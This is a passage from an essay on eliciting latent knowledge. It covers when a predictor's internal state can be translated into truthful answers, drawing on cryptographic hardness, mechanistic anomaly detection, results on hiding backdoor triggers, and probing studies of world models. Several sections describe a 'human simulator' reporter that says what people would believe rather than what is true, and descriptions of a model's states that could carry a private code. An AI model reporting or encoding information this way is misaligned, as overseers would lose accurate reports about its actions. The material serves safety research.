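exp( 1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3) )

Going from 896 bits to 2,048 bits, a common size for encryption keys, multiplies the computation needed by about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure and lists RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. At that rate, reading one answer would take about a trillion GPU-years.

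Such estimates hold only for particular methods and machines. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents found two ways to make older, shorter keys easier to attack, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers quickly, but only on a quantum computer that nobody has built yet.

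### How secure the hardness assumptions are

Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Factoring is in NP because anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying. If P equals NP, every function that is quick to compute is also quick to reverse, so the example with primes fails. The question was still open in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that the example works, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to reverse in nearly every case.

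A stronger assumption has turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, in which someone has to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition says that at least one of three yes-or-no variables has a certain value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps when there are *n* variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving aside smaller factors and a constant in the exponent, as

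2^( *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) )

Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an AI model had found without human input.

The improvement is slight at any practical size. If the missing constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 0.97*n* for a million variables, and still 0.66*n* for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm also brings nothing new for many other problems in NP, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Factoring never depended on the hypothesis, since the best known method was already far faster than 2^(*cn*) for a number of *n* bits. The result matters more for a scrambling method that takes only about *n* steps to scramble *n* bits. Reversing it is a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to *n*, so for large enough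 *n* it now takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, however small *c* is.

Other encryption relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers from Anthropic on these problems. One gives new attacks for a quantum computer, but these attacks pose no immediate threat. The other three support the security of lattice encryption. So it remains plausible, though unproved, that a state could contain an answer that no feasible computation can extract.

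### A key that nobody has

The code with primes uses a new pair for every state, so factoring one product doesn't help with the next. A trapdoor function, by contrast, scrambles its inputs in a way that anyone with a single short secret can always undo. In a toy version of RSA encryption, which is one example, the public numbers are 33 and 3. To scramble a number, you cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33, so 4 becomes 31. To unscramble 31, you raise it to the seventh power and keep the remainder again, which gives 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that the right power is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). No one knows a quick way to find the power without the factors when the larger public number has 617 digits.

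Suppose the predictor records the diamond's location as a single digit, adds a few hundred random digits, and scrambles the result in this way. Without the random digits, a reader could scramble the digits for "safe" and "gone" and see which result matched the record. A fast translator exists, because a computer with the key can unscramble a record in milliseconds. The translator is also short, because the key is a 1,024-bit prime, which fits in 128 bytes. But there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes of that length, and nobody knows which one to use.

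Labelled examples, which here are scrambled records paired with the right answers, would not help a learning algorithm find this translator. Anyone can make such examples by using the public numbers to scramble answers of their own. If the algorithm could learn from them to read new records, anyone could use it to break the encryption. So a reporter could fail to learn this translator however many ordinary scenes people labelled for it, even though the translator is short, fast and always right.

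### Translators that are too long

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters to make training favour the direct translator. This could fail because the direct translator may be longer than the human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. The simulator's length depends only on that human model, while the direct translator's length depends on how far the predictor's model is from the human's.

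Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor describes the room in terms of rigid bodies, the translator needs to know which bodies are people. If the predictor uses molecules, the translator also needs to know how molecules form bodies, and atoms and then fields could add further layers. With enough layers, the direct translator becomes a longer program than the human simulator, so the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this example realistic, and they note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They are more concerned that the inner workings of trained networks may be complicated enough to have the same effect.

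In their Game of Life example, the translator stores the pattern of cells for each type of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The sixteen forms of a glider fit in sixteen squares of nine cells, or 144 bits. The Caterpillar, another moving pattern, has almost 12 million live cells, but a person could predict its movement just by knowing that it advances 17 cells every 45 steps.

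Growth in proportion to size is the worst case, though. The Caterpillar's designers built it from many copies of much smaller patterns, so a program could generate it from instructions far shorter than a complete list of its cells. Only patterns without such regularities need the complete list.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest a way to shorten a translator that has to find diamonds among quarks. It could use a description of diamond as rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and search for a kind of quark arrangement that fits, instead of listing every arrangement that counts as diamond. The translator would be shorter, but the search would take a lot of computation. The description would also have to exclude the human simulator, which fits most of what people believe about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that such a description exists.

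The translator's running time can also grow with the size of the predictor. If a predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, they say, answering almost any question may require looking at many of them. A translator that read all the variables at a billion a second would need nearly three hours for each answer.

### Facts that the predictor has to unscramble

A good reply to the examples with encryption is that if a predictor's forecast depends on whether the diamond is gone, the predictor itself must extract that fact from its state. Suppose it forecasts a ripped screen if there was a theft and an intact one if there wasn't. Anyone can find out which by running the rest of the predictor from its current state and looking at the forecast. This takes no more computation than the predictor already needs to make the forecast. If the state contains only an encrypted record of the theft, the predictor's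 weights must contain the key or something that does the same job.

Christiano and colleagues hope to exploit a similar advantage by penalising reporters for the computation they use. The direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to start from the video and reason through the human's net. They also consider penalising the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The direct translator could then use only the computation up to the point where the predictor has worked out that a theft took place, before the video is finished.

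Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the rigging, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation time by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. That reporter answers "safe" before the direct translator can answer, and it is wrong if the theft goes ahead. So even if a direct translator exists and needs little computation, training may select a wrong reporter that needs less.

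The reply also doesn't cover facts that the predictor carries but does not use. Suppose the camera shows a sheet of paper with an encrypted message on it. To forecast that the paper will look the same in a minute, the predictor has to store the scrambled letters, which determine what the message says, but it never has to decrypt them. Christiano and colleagues also note that this kind of case might defeat the direct translator as well as the human simulator. A translator exists here only in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, because the predictor does not represent its meaning.

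The case is less clear when the predictor uses a fact only in scattered pieces, like the messy predictor that relies on thousands of separate correlations. Suppose its state contains 1,000 independent cues about whether the diamond is real, each right 55% of the time, and it never combines them. There is then no unscrambled version of the fact to find, but a translator that needs little computation still exists, because a majority vote of the cues is right about 99.9% of the time.

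Encryption allows a more extreme version. In the toy code, 2 becomes 8 and 7 becomes 13. The product of 8 and 13 is 104, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and 5 is the scrambled form of 14. A system can therefore multiply 2 by 7 without unscrambling either. Cryptographers have extended this to arbitrary calculations, so a predictor could in principle work on scrambled facts throughout and unscramble only the finished video. It would still need the key for that last step, and someone who found the key could unscramble the facts too. But there is no obvious reason for training to produce such a predictor, because the extra computation would not improve its forecasts.

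The reply therefore removes the one-way obstacle for facts that each change the forecast on their own, using an amount of computation comparable to forecasting itself. It helps much less with finding the right reading among a huge number of others.

### Gradient descent and human science

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the result. Christiano and colleagues contrast it with "doing science", their term for all the ways people improve their own model of the world through study, argument and experiment. They see no reason why the two processes should yield the same knowledge for the same effort. A more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, could well take much less compute to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds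 as it does.

This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, so that developers have little reason to skip it. Even if scientists aided by AI could eventually learn everything the predictor has learned, they might need far more computation than that. A thief's plan could then rely on physics that the predictor captures but the best available human model does not. Christiano and colleagues consider this case plausible but leave open the possibility that science can always keep up.

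They hope that people could understand a predictor's model without having to rediscover it. In their thought experiment about the aliens' program, finding the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the program correspond to familiar things might take only a few years, because the right correspondence could "click into place". If people could recognise the right translation in this way, developers could use that judgment to train the reporter.

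An AI could understand a question without being able to translate its world model into an answer. The essay *Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a hypothetical person in a room with a computer that forecasts camera images by simulating every molecule. The person may understand that we want to know what is actually happening, but still has to work it out from the simulation. Similarly, if an AI's training never required it to translate from its own model, it may never have learned to do so.

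### How short a description can be

The same essay describes an argument by Collin Burns, who researches how to detect what language models believe, that the right translator might have a short description. Suppose we had the correct answers to a list of questions that people cannot answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Reporters that only repeat human beliefs would get some of these questions wrong. If the list singled out the direct translator, the list and a rule for using it would completely describe that translator.

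For example, suppose 2¹⁰⁰ reporters agree with every answer that people can check, and each further question eliminates half of the remaining reporters. After 100 questions, only one is left. Its description consists of the 100 questions, their answers, and an instruction to find the reporter that fits. This description doesn't get longer as the predictor grows.

Newsroom America reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has solved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so it would no longer separate truth from human belief. For the vault, suitable questions would be about thefts that nobody can detect, but we don't have the answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and nobody would recognise the right reporter when it came up.

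The essay's own objection is that this measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores the work needed to carry out the instructions. The phrase "the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048" describes a 309-digit number in a few words, but it doesn't help anyone write the number down. Similarly, the direct translator could have a short description and still be enormous as a neural network, which is the form that training has to find. I think the argument shows that Kolmogorov complexity is probably not the obstacle, but it doesn't make the practical search any easier.

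### Translation without parallel texts

A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but only the right one is likely to turn a message of more than about 30 letters into sensible English, so codebreakers can tell when they have found it. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to languages that have no translated examples, possibly including sperm whale communication. Its method chooses, from a family of possible translators, the one whose output is most plausible as human language. In the two simplified models of language the paper analyses, the error falls as the language becomes more complex and as the two languages share more common ground.

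A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible translators, and we want to eliminate every one that mistranslates at least 10% of texts. If half of the mistranslations are obvious nonsense, a bad translator avoids producing any nonsense in *m* independent texts with a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. The expected number of bad translators that survive is at most

2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.95ᵐ

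which falls below 1% after about 13,600 texts. With correct translations to compare against, it would take about 6,600. Doing without them only doubles the amount of text needed. But this is a limit on data, and nobody could check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ translators one at a time.

The human simulator is the more serious problem for ELK because it never produces nonsense. Its answers always match what people would have concluded anyway, so the 0.95 in the calculation becomes 1, and no amount of data eliminates the simulator.

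Comparing answers across many videos might reveal something odd, however. Christiano and colleagues return to the plans that repeatedly access one location in memory, whose link to tampering only the predictor understands. Over many such plans, the two reporters would give these answers:

| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| There was tampering | 25% | 49% |
| The diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
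| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

The human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as competing explanations of each reassuring video, so it rarely reports both. People could notice this strange pattern and penalise it. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to hide such patterns. This would require information about the direction in which human expectations were wrong, but a model only twice as large as the human's might provide it, even if the predictor was a trillion times larger. They describe their reply as far from watertight, so some check of this kind might still favour the direct translator.

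### Same picture, different cause

ARC has since concentrated on a different way to tell the two reporters apart: looking at why their answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at one moment will usually still be there a minute later. The direct translator might satisfy this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for the diamond's presence at each time and a strong connection between the two neurons. The human simulator satisfies it by searching for a story that people would find coherent. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues called this approach probably their most exciting, but they could not say exactly what a "reason" was.

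In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) turned the idea into a method that needs no translator. In trusted scenes, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond. Researchers would look in the predictor's computation for an explanation of that forecast, then raise an alarm whenever a new plan leads to the same picture for a different reason. They wouldn't need to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms. But an alarm doesn't reveal where the diamond is, and a harmless change, such as a new kind of lighting, might also set it off.

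The same result can have two different causes, as a test for prime numbers shows. If *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, unless *n* divides *a*. The number 561 is not prime, since it is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes this test for every *a* that shares no prime factor with it. It passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Better tests can distinguish 561 from a prime, but for some pairs of mechanisms that produce the same result, there may be no efficient test to tell them apart.

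Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. A defender who can inspect the function must decide whether a given input is the trigger. Efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some others. But it is impossible for small circuits in general, if a strong cryptographic method of disguising programs works as expected. In the impossible cases, an attacker deliberately hides the trigger, and training has no evident reason to do that.

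Even without an attacker, a mechanism might have no explanation short enough to use. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) proposes that sufficiently surprising behaviour always has one. For example, a reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, about 1,000 of these would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none would is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit where none do presumably has some structure that explains it. The conjecture, which covers circuits of every size, is that each circuit with this kind of property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that for at least 99% of random circuits no false explanation would pass the check. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone could find the explanation quickly, so even if it is true, researchers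 might be able to check an explanation but have no way to find one.

ARC's more recent work tests how fully very small trained networks can be explained. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, and ARC released most of them as unsolved problems.

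## What trained networks have been found to keep and lose

A reporter needs to capture only the distinctions that people ask about, not explain the whole network. Researchers can look for such distinctions in networks that predict taxi routes, board game moves and orbits, where the right answers are already known. They can test whether a network represents an answer, whether it uses that answer, and whether its answers fit together. For example, a network might locate a taxi correctly at every moment without having a coherent map of the streets.

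### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to continue taxi routes. Each route was a line of text with the starting intersection, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The models never saw the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

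Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and a linear probe read the taxi's current intersection from the state with 91% to 99% accuracy. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. Because the columns are rarely full, a program that picks columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

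To test for coherence, the researchers compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any valid continuation of one route is also valid for the other, so a model with a good map should accept the same continuations for both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions and others passed over each other. When random detours replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

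These results suggested that the models represented the taxi's location but had no coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal states and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the states at each intersection to find a direction that represented that intersection. Then they edited the state so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

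They also found the streets. They put the direction for one intersection into the state, fed in a move, and watched which other direction grew most. For 77% of the streets they tested, it was the direction for the correct next intersection. Another part of the state works like a compass that points to the destination. Without it, the model still makes legal turns but has great difficulty reaching distant places.

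The map was wrong because the model lost track of where it was. The directions representing some 4,500 intersections overlap, because 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger. The model then turns as if it were at a different intersection. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions on routes like those in training, but 5.4% of positions in the test that produced the map.

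Vafa and colleagues had tried to rule out occasional slips by adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which gave a much better map. But the model's slips clustered in difficult rides rather than occurring at random. The coherence test was also sensitive to difficulty. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the state placed both taxis at the correct intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test.

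The other two models did much worse when Beckmann and colleagues examined them:

| Training routes | Accuracy of the 2024 probe for position | Intersections readable in 2026 | Intersections where edits usually worked | Next intersections recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, in traffic | 92% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

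The 2024 position figure is an average over positions in the test routes, while the 2026 figure counts the intersections that a different readout identifies at least 90% of the time. A model that tracks only busy intersections well could therefore have a high average and a low count.

All three models predict legal turns almost perfectly, but only one has a good map, so accurate prediction does not show that a network keeps the distinctions people need. The difference seems to come from the training data. Random walks enter and leave each intersection in many directions, while shortest routes reuse a few main streets. The random-walk model also had about 40 times as much text as the shortest-route model, but the traffic model had 14 times as much and was hardly better than the shortest-route model. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on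 randomly generated games did well on the coherence tests and one trained on championship games did badly. This fits the result of Grimm and colleagues that a model can be wrong in fewer ways when it has to serve more varied purposes.

The taxi model's illegal moves also show that a report can be faithful to the model without being correct. In about a quarter of these moves, the direction for a wrong intersection is the strongest. A reporter that reads the strongest direction then gives the wrong location, but the model's next move depends on that location. In another quarter, the direction for the true intersection is still the strongest, and weaker traces of other intersections cause the illegal move. The same reporter then gives the taxi's correct location, but its answer doesn't explain what the model does.

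### Boards that allow the same moves

The random-walk model places intersections with the same legal turns close together. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. In a smaller version, Beckmann and colleagues found signs that a model first learns to group intersections by legal turns and only later learns to distinguish those within a group. A network that stopped learning early could therefore predict turns well without representing where the taxi was.

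Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something similar in the board game Othello. They took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them a little more to report the whole board. The reported boards often had errors but frequently allowed the same moves as the real board, so the models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

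They also trained the models on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board, and checked how the models labelled other boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.84 for treating different boards differently. One that had learned to predict moves scored only 0.62, and it was most likely to confuse two boards when they had the same legal moves.

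*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kenneth Li and others, in which probes recovered the board from the state of a transformer trained on Othello. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but a network can carry the whole board and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new task. Reporting is also a new task. If researchers train a reporter by adjusting the whole network on a few labelled scenes, it may learn to answer from whatever the network already relies on, even if the state contains something better.

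### Ellipses and forces

Vafa and colleagues' main example in 2025 was planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, and its forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. Then they trained it further to give the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system, and the model's answers for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described the forces the model predicted. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and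 velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The way the researchers encoded positions probably contributed to this failure. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps of about 0.014 astronomical units (AU; 1 AU is the distance from the earth to the sun). Over a week, gravity moves the earth about 0.0145 AU away from where a straight line through its last two weekly positions would put it. That is only about one step, and rounding the three positions can introduce an error of up to two steps. A model can therefore learn almost nothing about the force from a few neighbouring positions and has to fit a longer stretch of the orbit.

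Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the encoding for a different reason. The model starts with an unrelated, random code for each step, so it has to learn which steps are next to each other. In the trained model, the best linear readout of the codes explained only 86% of the variation in position. Liu and colleagues replaced the steps with ordinary decimal coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see:

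| Positions the model can see | Fit of a linear probe for force | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model with a short memory represents something like Newton's forces, while one with a long memory fits an ellipse to the past orbit and continues along it, as Kepler did. The long-memory model forecasts better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for forecast accuracy would therefore favour the model in which forces are harder to find.

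This is a real difference in ontology between two successful predictors, but it doesn't prevent translation. In these simulations, the sun stays at the origin and always has the same mass. The force per unit of the planet's mass therefore depends only on its position **r**:

**F** = −**r** / |**r**|³

Both models receive the position, so an exact translator for force exists in both. Two successive positions are normally enough to work out the ellipse. The length of the memory affects which quantity a linear probe can read directly, and a slightly more complicated probe could compute the other. The evidence comes only from probes, so it shows that the models carry these quantities but not that they use them.

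In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 steps and gave the model a second task, reporting each planet's angular momentum (a measure of its motion around the sun that stays constant along an orbit). This improved the model's forecasts of positions, even though the part that reports angular momentum isn't used to make them. So a network can predict fairly well without a concept and still improve when people teach it the concept. But people need correct labels to teach it, and while a simulator can provide those for planets, nobody can provide them for undetectable thefts.

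### Variables that nobody could name

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which quantity to look for. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues tried to find a network's variables without a list of candidates. They trained a network to predict video of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) and estimated how many independent numbers were needed to describe the pendulum's state. The estimate was about 4.7, close to the four that physicists use: two angles and the speeds at which they change. But of the four variables they examined from the network, two corresponded only loosely to the angles, and they could not identify the other two.

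The network's variables can probably be translated, since there are four of them, as many as the pendulum's two angles and two speeds. Suppose a network stores *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two angles. Neither *u* nor *v* is an angle, but together they give *a* = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/2. Similarly, if four unfamiliar variables determine the pendulum's motion, they also determine its angles and speeds, so a translator exists even if nobody can name the variables one by one. The translator may still be complicated, because a network can mix quantities in ways that are much harder to undo than addition.

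Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how much such mixing affects a network itself. In their task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They gave a model called LeWM the true positions and speeds after passing them through layers that reversibly scrambled the numbers. The system solved the task with zero or one scrambling layer but failed with two or three, even though the input still contained all the information. Unfamiliar coordinates can therefore make a world hard to learn as well as hard to read, which may push training toward simple coordinates where they are available.

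### Reading the present and reading a forecast

In their main experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model, LeWM, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simple simulated physics tasks. They trained small networks to read the physical situation from each model's state, and measured the errors as a percentage of the error the same method gets from shuffled data. In most conditions the errors were at most 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for speeds, so by this standard the models kept the information people would ask about.

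Each model then predicted its future states from a sequence of actions, and these predictions were compared with the states it computed from observations of what actually happened. When TD-MPC2 learned the cart task from images, its predictions explained only 30% of the variation in the later states after ten steps. A version that received exact positions and speeds reached 97%. Supplying the correct speeds alongside the images raised the figure to 81%, so poor estimates of speed from images were a large part of the problem.

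TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could still solve tasks when their predictions were poor. TD-MPC2 also has networks that estimate future rewards and suggest actions, and these seem to make up for the bad predictions. Without those networks, the TD-MPC2 versions trained on images had to plan with the predicted states alone and did much worse on two of the three tasks.

This matters for the SmartVault because its reporter has to answer questions about plans that nobody has carried out. It needs to read where the diamond will be from a predicted state, and a readout that works on present states may fail on predicted ones, which checks on present states would not reveal. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a perfect model's predictions in a simulation, the physical situation remained perfectly readable from the model's states, but performance fell.

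Christou and colleagues show that known physics can help a model keep familiar variables accurate. They compared an ordinary video model with one that estimates the initial position and speed from images and then applies learned equations of motion. Over 400 steps, the average error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from about 50 degrees to 13. The physics-based model also did better on the double pendulum, where it was given the correct formula for kinetic energy. Both models learned from correct positions and speeds, so the comparison doesn't show whether a network would find these variables without help.

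### Whether networks converge

If capable networks all came to represent the world in the same way, a translator built for one might work for others. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Some measures of similarity can mislead because they rise with the size of the networks. If two networks each represent 1,000 pictures with at least 1,000 numbers per picture, a linear map can almost always match one network's states to the other's exactly, even if both networks are random. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić corrected the usual measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, but still found agreement between networks about which inputs are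 close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this more limited claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

For example, two networks might both place a photograph of a poodle near photographs of other dogs, but one might place dogs as a group closer to wolves and the other might place them closer to sofas. Having the same neighbours would be enough for many human questions, because a reporter could give each new scene the same label as the labelled scenes nearest to it. But the nearest neighbours of a perfect fake diamond may well be real diamonds. Networks can converge and all leave out the same distinction, so convergence doesn't guarantee that a human question has an answer.

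Scientific models offer a better test than models of photographs and text, since atoms and proteins don't come in human categories. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models represented structures similar to their training data in similar ways. On structures very unlike their training data, almost all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement between models on these structures is a sign that they have all lost the relevant distinctions.

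Other scientific models contain recognisable categories that nobody taught them. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou broke down the states of a protein model trained only on amino acid sequences, and matched the features to up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Pierucci and colleagues mention models that learned, without human labels, the syllables and phrases of canary song and the categories of dolphins' signature whistles. They also describe a map of smells, learned by a network from molecules, that preserves the similarities people perceive and predicts how distantly related animals respond. These results support the view that some human categories follow real divisions in the world. However, the researchers confirmed most of these results by comparing the models with categories they already had.

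### Putting states into words

Researchers can also study what a network represents by having a model describe its internal states in words. Pierucci and colleagues discuss two methods. A Natural Language Autoencoder turns an internal state into a written description, then tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt state, the more of the original the description has preserved. The Jacobian Lens instead looks for patterns in the state that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. These patterns, called J-space, make up only part of the network's activity.

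A description can score highly for rebuilding a state without answering a particular question. Suppose a state has 1,000 independent parts of equal size, and one of them records whether the diamond is real. A description that preserves all the others scores 99.9% but leaves out the part needed to tell whether the diamond is real. The description could also mislead people if the two halves of the system develop a private code, in which a sentence about the weather stands for something unrelated to weather. The rebuilt state would then be accurate, but a person reading the sentence would learn nothing true from it.

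A causal test would help with the first problem. Researchers could replace the original state with the one rebuilt from the description and let the predictor continue. If it no longer forecasts that the fake screen will rip, the description has lost information about the theft, even if the overall score is high. For the second problem, they could edit the description to say that the diamond is gone, rebuild the state from the edited text, and check whether the forecast changes as a reader would expect.

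The Jacobian Lens finds what affects a model's words, so it could miss information that a predictor trained on both speech and video might use only to forecast images. For example, a theft that will never come up in conversation could affect the predicted video without being in J-space. A low score on either method would be inconclusive, because people ask about only a few of the distinctions in a state. If words preserve 20% of the state and that includes the diamond, that is enough for the reporter.

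### Human data and human search terms

It is hard to draw general conclusions from these studies, partly because most of the models learned from data that people had already organised. Photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and text uses human categories. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Finding those facts in a language model therefore doesn't show that its training led it to discover them.

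The bias also affects the experiments on taxis and planets. Each taxi route names its starting intersection and destination, so the data already divide Manhattan into separate intersections. The orbit data list the planets in the same order at every time step, so the network never has to work out which planet is which from one time step to the next. None of these experiments tests whether a predictor would develop the idea of a lasting object on its own.

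The second bias is that researchers mostly search for concepts they already have, which is also the bias behind the Fermi paradox that Pierucci and colleagues describe. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate the risk with a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which chains of falling dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. A researcher could find the state of every domino inside a model that predicts the dominoes and still miss that one domino never falls because 641, the number being tested, is prime.

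This bias can make networks look more or less human than they are. Successful searches make them look more human because nobody reports the concepts that nobody looked for. A search can also miss a familiar concept that the network has stored in an unfamiliar form, which can make the network look more alien. The orbit model that fits ellipses scores worse on a linear probe for force, although its input determines the force exactly.

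As a remedy, Pierucci and colleagues propose finding structures that affect behaviour before deciding what they mean. As safeguards, researchers would look for candidates in one set of data and confirm them in another, and compare the effect of changing each candidate with the effect of random changes of the same size. Changing the candidates is essential because features that seem to correspond to a clear concept sometimes have little effect on what the network does.

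This method looks for xeno-representations, the distinctions that models have and people lack. People may be able to learn some of them, as when chess grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero. A reporter faces the opposite risk, that people have a concept the predictor lacks. Showing that a concept is missing takes a different experiment, because a list of what researchers found in a network can't prove that something is absent.

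### A fair test for a missing concept

A fair test needs a question whose answer can be worked out from the data but isn't given in advance, and a way to control how much the forecast depends on that answer. Suppose a network learns to predict simulated videos of two identical balls. In the first frame, a light marks one of them. The light then goes out and the balls move around in full view, so a careful viewer can follow the marked ball. In a fraction *f* of the videos, chosen at random, the marked ball flashes at the end. The human question is "Which ball was marked?" The experimenters record the answer but never use it in training.

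A network that loses track of the ball has to give each ball a 50% chance of being the one that flashes. This adds one bit to its loss in every video with a flash, or *f* bits per video on average. Researchers could train separate networks with values of *f* from 0 to 1 to find out how much a distinction has to reduce the loss before a network keeps it.

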